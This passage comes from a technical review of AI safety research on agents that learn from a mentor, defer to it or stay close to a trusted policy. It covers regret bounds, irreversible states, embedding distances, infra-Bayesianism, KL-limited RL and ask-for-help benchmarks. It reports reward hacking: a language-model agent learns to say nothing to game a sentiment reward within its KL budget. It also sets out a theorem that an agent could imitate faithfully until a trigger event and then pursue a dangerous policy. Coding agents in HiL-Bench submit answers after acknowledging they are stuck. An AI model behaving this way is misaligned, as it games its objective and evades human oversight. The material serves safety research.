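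1. It gives a weight to each policy in a finite approximation of the class and draws one at random in proportion to the weights. That policy proposes an action.
2. It looks for the nearest earlier query in which the mentor took the same action. If that query is more than a distance r away, it queries the mentor.
3. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. It also queries at random steps, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers.

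The weights limit the number of mistakes and the distance check limits the cost of each one to L · r. In one dimension with a million steps, the recommended r is 0.0001. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the dimension of the class, the algorithm makes about 100,000 queries and 100 mistakes, for a total regret of 0.01L. In general, with a class of dimension d, the regret is at most on the order of

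(dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

and the number of queries grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both the total regret and the query rate go to zero.

A learnable class also isn't enough without local generalization. Suppose one of the 100,000 sections requires a different action, and any wrong action is fatal. The class of policies with one such interval has a VC dimension of only 2. But a robot that makes 10,000 queries still has at least a 90% chance of making none of them in the exceptional section, even though it will enter that section about ten times.

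The finite-dimension condition isn't always necessary. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give another algorithm for situations that lie on a line, where the mentor's policy changes only a few times along it. The class of such policies can have infinite Littlestone dimension. The algorithm divides the line into intervals, queries the mentor once in each, and splits the intervals it visits most. With one policy change, L = 1 and a million steps, it needs at most about 158,000 queries for a regret of at most 0.004.

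### The mentor's policy still has to be in the class

These results require an exact model of the mentor instead of a true model of the world. If the porter's policy is outside the class and even the best policy inside it is wrong 1% of the time, the robot could make 10,000 mistakes in a million steps. If each mistake can add as much as r = 0.0001 to the regret, the total could reach 1, which makes the guarantee useless. Reducing r to a millionth would lower the total to 0.01, but the robot might then have to query the porter at nearly every step.

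In their language-model experiments comparing experts inside and outside the student's class, Zhang and colleagues also tested students on number puzzles with a larger range than in training. Students with a realizable expert matched it on these puzzles, while students trained on a source outside their class did much worse. The two groups again differed in more than realizability, but the result suggests that good imitation on familiar tasks may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

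A network of fixed size and numerical precision has finite VC and Littlestone dimensions, but the regret bound grows in proportion to them. The Inception network that fitted random labels has a dimension of at most 53 million. At that upper limit, the bound's T^(−1/3) factor offsets the dimension only after about 10²³ steps, even if the situations lie on a line. The algorithm must also update a weight for every policy in its approximation of the class, which could contain about 10¹¹² policies under the proof's bound for a VC dimension of 20. Plaut, Zhu and Russell hope to replace the list of policies with calls to an optimization procedure, as researchers have done for ordinary online learning.

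### Actions that can't be undone

The regret in the first paper compares the agent with the mentor in the situations the agent reaches. It therefore overlooks the harm done when a robot drives into a dead end where the porter couldn't do any better. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the rewards from a complete run by the agent with those from a complete run by the mentor, both from the same starting state. In its setting, the environment never resets, and some states may be impossible to leave.

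The algorithm stays the same, but local generalization must now also cover the effects of actions. The distribution over next states under the mentor's action in s must be within L · ‖s − s′‖, in total variation distance, of the distribution under the action the mentor would take in s′. The proof treats each such difference as a chance of catastrophe. If these chances add up to at most 0.001 over a million steps, the agent's distribution over states stays within 0.001 of the mentor's. With rewards between 0 and 1, this difference reduces the agent's total reward by at most about 1,000 out of a possible million.

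The total lost reward and the number of queries both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so their per-step averages go to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for irreversible environments with infinitely many states. Earlier guarantees with a mentor, including one by Kosoy in 2019, assumed finitely many states.

The paper assumes that the mentor's policy is in the policy class, and calls this assumption realizability. Without it, the usual bounds for online learning, which grow as √T, are too weak for the last step of the proof. The paper also acknowledges that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, because it needs a known policy class, fully observable states and perfect distance measurements.

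The bound on the query rate also falls slowly when the dimension n of the state space is large. For 256-dimensional states, halving the bound takes about 5 × 10¹⁵⁴ times as many steps. This is too pessimistic if the states a robot meets vary in only a few directions, but an unfamiliar state may differ from them in other directions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that existing data could considerably reduce the number of queries, since their agent currently learns only from the mentor.

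### Distances inside a network

Local generalization depends on how the designers represent situations. Suppose the porter keeps driving when it is one centimetre from the stairs but stops at the edge, where driving on means certain disaster. If the distance between situations is the difference in position in metres, L must be at least 100. If the safe and fatal positions can be arbitrarily close, no finite L is large enough. A representation that includes whether there is a drop ahead could place the two situations far apart.

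Pixels don't provide such a representation. Suppose a camera image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the edge of a staircase changes 30 of them by 0.5. This moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 2.7. A change in lighting that shifts every number by 0.1 moves it about 5.5, so a robot cautious enough to query at the stairs would also query when the lighting changed by that much.

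Designers could instead measure distances in an *embedding*, the list of numbers that a trained network computes from its input. This can fail because of *feature collapse*, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes as a network giving unfamiliar inputs nearly the same features as familiar ones. If stairs and level floor have the same embedding, the distance between them is 0, but the same action by the porter is not equally safe on both, so no value of L satisfies the inequality. The algorithm would find a familiar situation nearby and let the porter drive on without asking.

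A network can score well on a test even when its features for different classes are strongly correlated, which can make its uncertainty estimates unreliable. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) trained two small networks to separate two crescents of points. Both were about 99% accurate, but one had strongly correlated features for the two classes.

One remedy is to require that distances in the embedding stay within fixed multiples of distances between inputs. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that the upper limit makes the network less sensitive to meaningless noise, and the lower limit prevents it from merging distinct inputs. A layer can satisfy both limits by adding to its input a correction that changes by at most a fraction c of any change in the input. The layer then multiplies distances by a factor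 between 1 − c and 1 + c. These factors compound across layers, so with c = 0.5 and 20 layers, two inputs could end up a million times closer together.

*Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) points out that the guarantee also fails for layers that reduce an image's resolution. Under mild conditions, the correction layers still preserve distances between blurred versions of their inputs, but blurring could erase a thin line at the edge of a step. Even preserving pixel distances perfectly would leave the lighting problem unsolved.

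Widely used embeddings can miss large differences. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for pairs of images whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP, a vision-language model, but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a model trained only on images. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.) The search found visually different images that CLIP hardly distinguished, but it doesn't show how common such pairs are.

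Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed check meant to detect when a rewrite changed an instruction's meaning. The check missed all 56 harmful edits. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in one instruction left the cosine similarity at 0.96, far above the cutoff of 0.6. The harmful edits scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so a cutoff strict enough to catch every harmful edit would also have rejected every faithful rewrite. An agent that measured distance this way would have to query almost constantly or accept some reversals as familiar.

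The samples were small, and the check compared instructions rather than situations. Some other embeddings did better. When Frias matched the amount of shared wording, the best two scored a paraphrase higher than a reversal about 79–90% of the time. But when the deployed check was switched to one of these, it did no better than chance on separately written texts.

An embedding can contain information that the distance barely reflects. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" to a phrase shifts a vision-language model's text embedding in a fairly consistent direction. The failure was in the similarity score that compares the text with images.

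Designers could train an embedding to separate situations in which the porter acts differently. That would help with differences in the training data, but the embedding must also separate stairs from level floor before the robot has seen any stairs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell consider it an open question whether standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs measure a distance that satisfies local generalization.

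### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Kosoy's *infra-Bayesianism* keeps the idea of a true hypothesis but allows it to be incomplete. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single distribution. The agent judges an action by its worst expected result across the set.

Suppose an agent can bet on each flip in a long sequence, winning 1 if it is right and losing 2 if it is wrong. Every even-numbered flip lands heads. The odd-numbered flips follow a rule too complicated for the agent to model, and for the first million flips they land heads half the time.

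A Bayesian agent that considers only coins with a fixed bias concludes that heads has a probability of 75%. It bets on heads every time and is 250,000 ahead after a million flips. Then all the odd-numbered flips start landing tails. The agent keeps betting on heads until its estimate drops to two thirds, which takes another 500,000 flips, and it loses all its winnings.

An infra-Bayesian agent can have the hypothesis that even-numbered flips land heads and odd-numbered flips can land either way, in any pattern. Under this hypothesis, a bet on an odd flip has a worst case of −2, so the agent declines it. It bets only on even flips and wins 500,000 per million flips, however the odd flips land.

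Under the *quasi-realizable* assumption, the class must contain a true partial description of the sequence, but not a complete one. The learner then only has to do about as well as an agent that knows this partial description and plans for the worst about everything else.

This can be much easier than competing with the best possible action. Suppose a robot chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its reward depends only on the speed. Three trials are enough to identify the reward function if it is quadratic, but if it can be any function, testing one speed reveals nothing about the others. In the quasi-realizable case, each hypothesis is that the reward never falls below a particular quadratic. Among the hypotheses not yet ruled out, the robot picks the one whose quadratic has the highest peak and tries the speed at that peak. It either gets at least the predicted reward or rules out the hypothesis.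 With 1,000 hypotheses, one of them true, at most 999 trials can fall short.

Partial hypotheses would also help in the second building, where the model with the staircase lost almost all its weight because its probability of the lift being busy was 0.57 instead of 0.5. A hypothesis that included the staircase and allowed any probability from 0.4 to 0.6 for the lift would be true, so a million observations of the lift would give the robot no reason to reject it.

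This tolerance weakens the guarantee, but the loss per step doesn't grow over time. If the hypothesis about the coin is only that even flips land heads at least 95% of the time, the worst-case value of a bet falls from 1 to 0.85. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true but guarantees nothing, so the class has to contain a true hypothesis that is specific enough to be useful.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) points out another advantage when the environment contains other agents. Suppose two players each assume that the other's strategy is in some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may be outside it, in which case at least one player's assumption is false. Realizability also tends to fail if the other agent is as complex as the learner, which a human mentor may well be. A partial hypothesis could describe some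 of the mentor's habits and leave the rest open.

### What the theorems cover

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proved regret bounds for a learner that repeatedly chooses among actions, where each action has an unknown set of possible outcome distributions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory to a much broader range of problems, including reinforcement learning with finitely many states. It describes the realizability assumption in this framework as "much weaker and more realistic", but doesn't address how much computation a learner needs.

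Kosoy and Pathak study hypotheses that are linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. An adversary can choose any outcome distribution whose average satisfies the true equations. The set of actions and the set of outcomes are each a ball, and the reward is linear. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and has regret of roughly √T after T rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is about 1,000 after a million rounds, and no algorithm can do much better.

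A simpler version of their algorithm repeats one action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. If the average falls outside the region the learner considers possible, the learner enlarges the region. The learner may never learn all the true equations, because the adversary may never use some of the possible outcomes, but it doesn't need to know about outcomes that are never used. With blocks of 10,000 rounds, the algorithm's regret after a million rounds is on the order of 20,000.

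Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalizations of the linear problem are NP-hard. Neural networks are a far larger generalization, so a similarly efficient guarantee for them seems unlikely without further restrictions, though training could still work in practice. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements the approach, but in a finite setting.

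An agent that must avoid disasters faces a more immediate problem. The simpler algorithm is pessimistic about the outcomes it considers possible but optimistic about which outcomes are possible. If it has no information about an action's outcomes, it tries the action to learn them. The speed-choosing robot also tests the most promising hypothesis first. This is fine when a bad result loses only one round's reward, but a robot that explored a staircase this way would fall, and the theorem's setting includes no mentor to prevent it.

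A neural agent could use partial hypotheses if its network output a range for each probability instead of a single number. But records from the hall still wouldn't show which ranges are correct in the corridor. A range that allowed for a fall would keep a pessimistic robot off the stairs, but a narrow range around "level floor" would fit those records equally well.

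## Experiments with neural agents that defer or stay close to a trusted policy

Experiments with trained networks test parts of this theory. Some use agents that must stay close to a learned imitation of a trusted policy, and others use agents that can ask for help.

### When a KL limit fails to constrain an agent

Designers may want the robot to earn more reward than the porter does, without doing anything the porter would never do. A common method is to maximize reward while limiting the KL divergence of the robot's policy from a *base policy*. This divergence is infinite if the robot ever takes an action that the base policy never takes. If the base policy were the porter's own, any finite limit would therefore rule out actions the porter never takes. In practice, the base policy is usually a learned imitation, which for language models is typically a network trained to predict human text.

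*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much weaker the limit can then become. Suppose the porter never drives onto the stairs, but a Bayesian imitator gives that action a probability of one in a million because it can't yet rule it out. The imitator still predicts the porter extremely well, with only about a millionth of a nat of extra log loss. But a robot that always drives onto the stairs has a divergence of only ln(1,000,000), or about 14 nats, from the imitator, while its divergence from the porter is infinite.

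Their main theorem extends this to the rest of an agent's life. Let U be a utility function that would be dangerous to maximize, and let E be an event that has not happened yet. For every model of the mentor, the imitator's class contains a copy that makes the same predictions until E, and then predicts that the mentor will follow a policy that nearly maximizes U. If each copy's program is at most Δ bits longer than the original, the copies together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the posterior when E happens. An agent can then switch to the nearly maximizing policy at a total divergence of less than Δ bits, where

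Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d.

K is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, s is a number that determines when the search for a policy stops, and d is a constant. If Δ is 20, the switch requires at most about 14 nats, whether the agent continues for a hundred steps or a million.

Cohen and Hutter's disaster copies are built the same way, but they protect an agent that plans for the worst case. Here the copies predict that the mentor will act recklessly, and the agent can take any action the imitator predicts the mentor might take.

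More demonstrations hardly help, because Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that as demonstrations accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The event of reaching step 10¹⁰⁰, for example, takes very few bits to describe. An agent could imitate the mentor faithfully until such an event and then use its whole KL allowance.

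Realizability doesn't prevent this failure. The theorem uses the class of all computable models, which can include the mentor's true policy with a reasonable weight but is also large enough to include the copies. The theorem proves only that a dangerous policy exists within the limit, and doesn't establish whether training would find it.

A limit on total variation distance would be worse, because with a 1% limit the robot could drive onto the stairs 1% of the time even if the base policy were identical to the porter's.

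### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. Their agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received a higher reward for more positive replies. Mixtral was also the base policy for the teacher. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent's network kept its total divergence from Mixtral within 10 or 20 nats.

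With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of it. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent adopted the silent strategy less reliably.

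A budget of 10 nats is enough to raise an event's probability from one in 22,000 to certainty. The researchers doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of a model of human behaviour but was more than 10 nats from actual human behaviour.

They also doubled the conversation length without raising the budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. With a 10-nat budget, empty replies were about as frequent as in the shorter conversations, and with 20 nats they were more frequent. A small average divergence per token therefore offers little reassurance in a long conversation. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained base model to the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of pairs and to the 20-nat agent in 88.7%.

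This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can exploit the small probabilities a network gives to simple behaviour that its demonstrators would avoid. It supports the theorem less strongly, because silence is simple for reasons other than maximizing reward, and Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian learner. The resulting behaviour was only rude, so the experiment can't show whether a trained agent would find a catastrophic policy within the same budget.

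### Restoring the limit with queries

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with the pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does, as long as the mentor's true policy stays in the imitator's top set. Lowering the base policy's probabilities can only increase an agent's divergence from it, so any agent within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the mentor. In the staircase example, the pessimistic imitator would give driving onto the stairs a probability of 0, so the robot could not do it under any finite divergence budget.

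This again requires the realizability assumption, because the true policy needs enough prior weight to stay in the top set. The agent may also have to query the mentor again when the models in the top set disagree.

The researchers could not test this remedy because nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator with a practical network. They suggest that an ensemble might be a start. But where catastrophes are possible, they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble without a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant parts of the posterior.

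### Imitators that are too certain

An ordinary trained network can have the opposite problem from the Bayesian imitator and be too certain in unfamiliar states. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate experts at simulated tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. For each state, the network predicts an average action and a variance. The variance was fairly small along the experts' paths and collapsed to nearly zero away from them, where it should have been large. The collapse got worse as training continued.

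This distorts the KL penalty, which contains the term

(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²),

where μ is the agent's average action and μ₀ and σ₀ are the imitator's average and standard deviation. If the two averages differ by 1, the term is 50 when σ₀ is 0.1 and 5,000 when it is 0.01. The penalty therefore pulls the agent hardest toward the imitator's guesses in places where the demonstrations say nothing. Rudner and colleagues prove that the gradient grows without limit as the variance shrinks, and find that this makes learning slow and unstable. A Gaussian process, whose variance grows with distance from the data, solved the problem, and agents trained with it did much better on walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

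The study shows that a network's predicted variance can be lowest on unfamiliar inputs, where it should be highest. If the robot called the porter only when this variance was high, it would be least likely to call in an unfamiliar corridor. But the variance comes from a single network, and several such networks might still disagree there. The experiments also measured reward and included no mentor, so they don't show how often a Gaussian process would flag a rare hazard in time.

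### Asking for help in unfamiliar levels

In CoinRun, agents trained on levels with the coin always at the far right ran past it when it was somewhere else. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether asking for help would fix this. The mentor was a second network, trained on levels with the coin in random places. At any step, the agent could use the mentor's action instead of its own.

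Five of the triggers they compared used the agent's action probabilities. One queried the mentor when the probability of the most likely action fell below a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds using the training levels, so they could make the agent query on about 5% or 50% of steps. Two other triggers used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that flags observations far from those seen in training. One applied it to the screen image and the other to the agent's internal features.

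Over 1,000 levels per experiment, every trigger did better than never asking. But the triggers based on action probabilities mostly fired when the agent reached the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking at random, with a fixed probability at each step, worked better than these triggers and about as well as the anomaly detectors.

Random queries help in CoinRun because the mentor has many chances to steer the agent toward the coin. They would not protect the robot well against a single fatal action. If the robot queried its mentor on a random 20% of steps, it would still have an 80% chance of not asking at the top of the stairs.

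To find out how much better a trigger could be, the researchers trained two more triggers directly on the test levels, with access to the mentor. The one given the screen image queried the mentor on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given the agent's internal features queried on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Both did far better than the other triggers, and better than the mentor acting alone.

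This suggests that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all, since running right had always been enough to earn the reward. If that is correct, the problem arose in training, before the agent had to judge its uncertainty, and no trigger that relied on those features could have recognized a misplaced coin. The evidence is indirect, though, since the second trigger might have used ledges because they were easier to learn. The agent also loses only some reward when it misses a coin, so the experiment provides little evidence about hazards that allow no second attempt.

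In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, called YRC-Bench, across 19 environments: three grid worlds, eleven video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agent first masters an easier or more limited set of tasks without access to the mentor, then faces unfamiliar ones with the mentor available. Each query carries a penalty, and the score averages performance over a range of penalties instead of fixing a query rate. At the largest penalty, an agent that always asks gets a total reward of about zero.

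None of the 23 methods was best in more than three environments, and random queries again did surprisingly well. For comparison, the researchers trained an oracle with access to the mentor and the test tasks. On a box-packing task, even the weakest version of the oracle scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best ordinary method. The gap was wider on the other four robot-arm tasks.

Badly chosen thresholds were rarely the main cause. Choosing thresholds with full knowledge of test performance hardly improved most results, but replacing the simple triggers with the oracle's neural policies substantially improved performance in 10 of the 19 environments.

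Simple triggers came close to the oracle in three environments. One of these, LavaGap, has the closest thing to a catastrophe in the benchmark, because touching the lava ends the attempt. But the agent had trained on a smaller version of the same task, so it had already encountered lava. The result shows that a simple trigger can work for a hazard covered by the training data, but not what would happen if the agent first encountered lava in the test.

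### Language models that ask too rarely

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents notice missing information. It alters 300 database and software tasks so that three to five necessary details in each are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. Agents can call a tool that simulates a human colleague and supplies a detail only when asked about it specifically. The table gives the share of tasks that leading models from early 2026 solved in at least one of three attempts, and the share of the problem details they asked about.

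| Model | Task type | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Details asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
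| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The models could complete most of the work, so capacity was not the main obstacle. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without detecting a gap. Claude detected gaps more often but did not always act on them. In 45% of its failures in one category, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. An agent can therefore represent its uncertainty and still fail to defer.

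The agents also had to explore before they could tell what was missing. On the database tasks, Claude asked about 61% of the problem details when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. Exploring a database is harmless, but a robot that has to approach the stairs to discover them may fall before it can ask.

Rewarding a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions and penalizing it for irrelevant ones made it better at both asking questions and solving tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. But both sets of tasks contain gaps that people inserted deliberately, so this transfer may not extend to other kinds of danger.

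### Confidence and the cost of an error

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) show in *Act or Escalate?* that an agent with accurate confidence estimates should act only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − 1/R, where an error is R times as bad as a query. They tested eight language models on predictions of human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan. When the prompt stated how accurate a prediction was likely to be, GPT-5-mini deferred half the time at a stated accuracy of about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at about 91%. Without that information, in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition, the models acted as if they were more accurate than they were.

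After fine-tuning on worked cost calculations, a 9-billion-parameter model made nearly all its decisions correctly when the prompt stated its accuracy, even on a dataset it had not trained on. When the researchers removed the accuracy from the prompt, the model made up a figure, and only about 84% of its decisions were correct. The model had learned to use an estimate of its own reliability without learning how to obtain one.

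Rare catastrophes make the second problem much harder. If an error is a million times as bad as a query, the agent should act only when it is at least 99.9999% likely to be right. An agent whose estimates are a tenth of a percentage point too high would accept about 1,000 times the permitted risk. Current estimates are much less accurate than that. In one condition, a model in the study overestimated its accuracy by 41 points.

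Other work also depends on calibration. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that when Gemma 3 27B uses its own threshold for abstaining, it becomes more likely to abstain than to answer only when its confidence falls below about 39%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proves a regret bound for a model that hands difficult tasks to a stronger one. The bound depends on how well calibrated the model's beliefs about its own success are, and the paper leaves open whether current language models are calibrated well enough.

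*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) rewards a model when its repeated judgments of whether it can do a task agree. This made two small models better at recognizing unanswerable questions, but it doesn't ensure calibration, because a model that is wrong in the same way every time would also receive the full reward.

### Training agents to fall back

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly train the model's decision to stop. The model gets a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and c, a value between 0 and 1, for a safe fallback such as answering "I don't know".

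Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed with these rewards. In a maze with an easily reached safe square, one standard method learned to go there every time when c was 0.3 or more, and almost never when c was 0.1. This happens because the gradient shrinks as one outcome becomes nearly certain, so an agent that falls back 99.9% of the time gets almost no signal to try anything else. The robot would then call the porter at every step, which is safe but useless.

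Arora and colleagues instead maximize

(1 − c) · ln p_S + c · ln(1 − p_E),

where p_S and p_E are the probabilities of success and error. The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes unlikely, so the gradient doesn't vanish when the agent always falls back. On AIME competition problems, telling a trained 4-billion-parameter model to be cautious instead of optimistic reduced its errors from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, at a cost of only 3.1 percentage points of success. Even so, these figures imply that at least a third of the answers it did give were wrong. The model also abstained more on unanswerable questions from other fields, such as medicine and history, which is some evidence that the behaviour transfers.

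Their Minesweeper experiment is closer to the robot's situation, because uncovering a mine ends the game. The agent could fall back by avoiding mines without finishing the board. With c at 0.5, it hit a mine in 6.0% of games and finished the board in 77.4%. An agent that earned nothing for falling back hit a mine in 17.0% and finished in 67.4%. The agents were trained on puzzles designed for 8 moves and tested on puzzles designed for 12, so the caution carried over to longer games.

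Even if the agent had hit no mines in the 500 test puzzles, its true error rate could have been as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million puzzles without an error. The agent also learned caution by hitting mines during training. Outside a simulator, a robot can't learn to avoid stairs this way if its first fall would destroy it.
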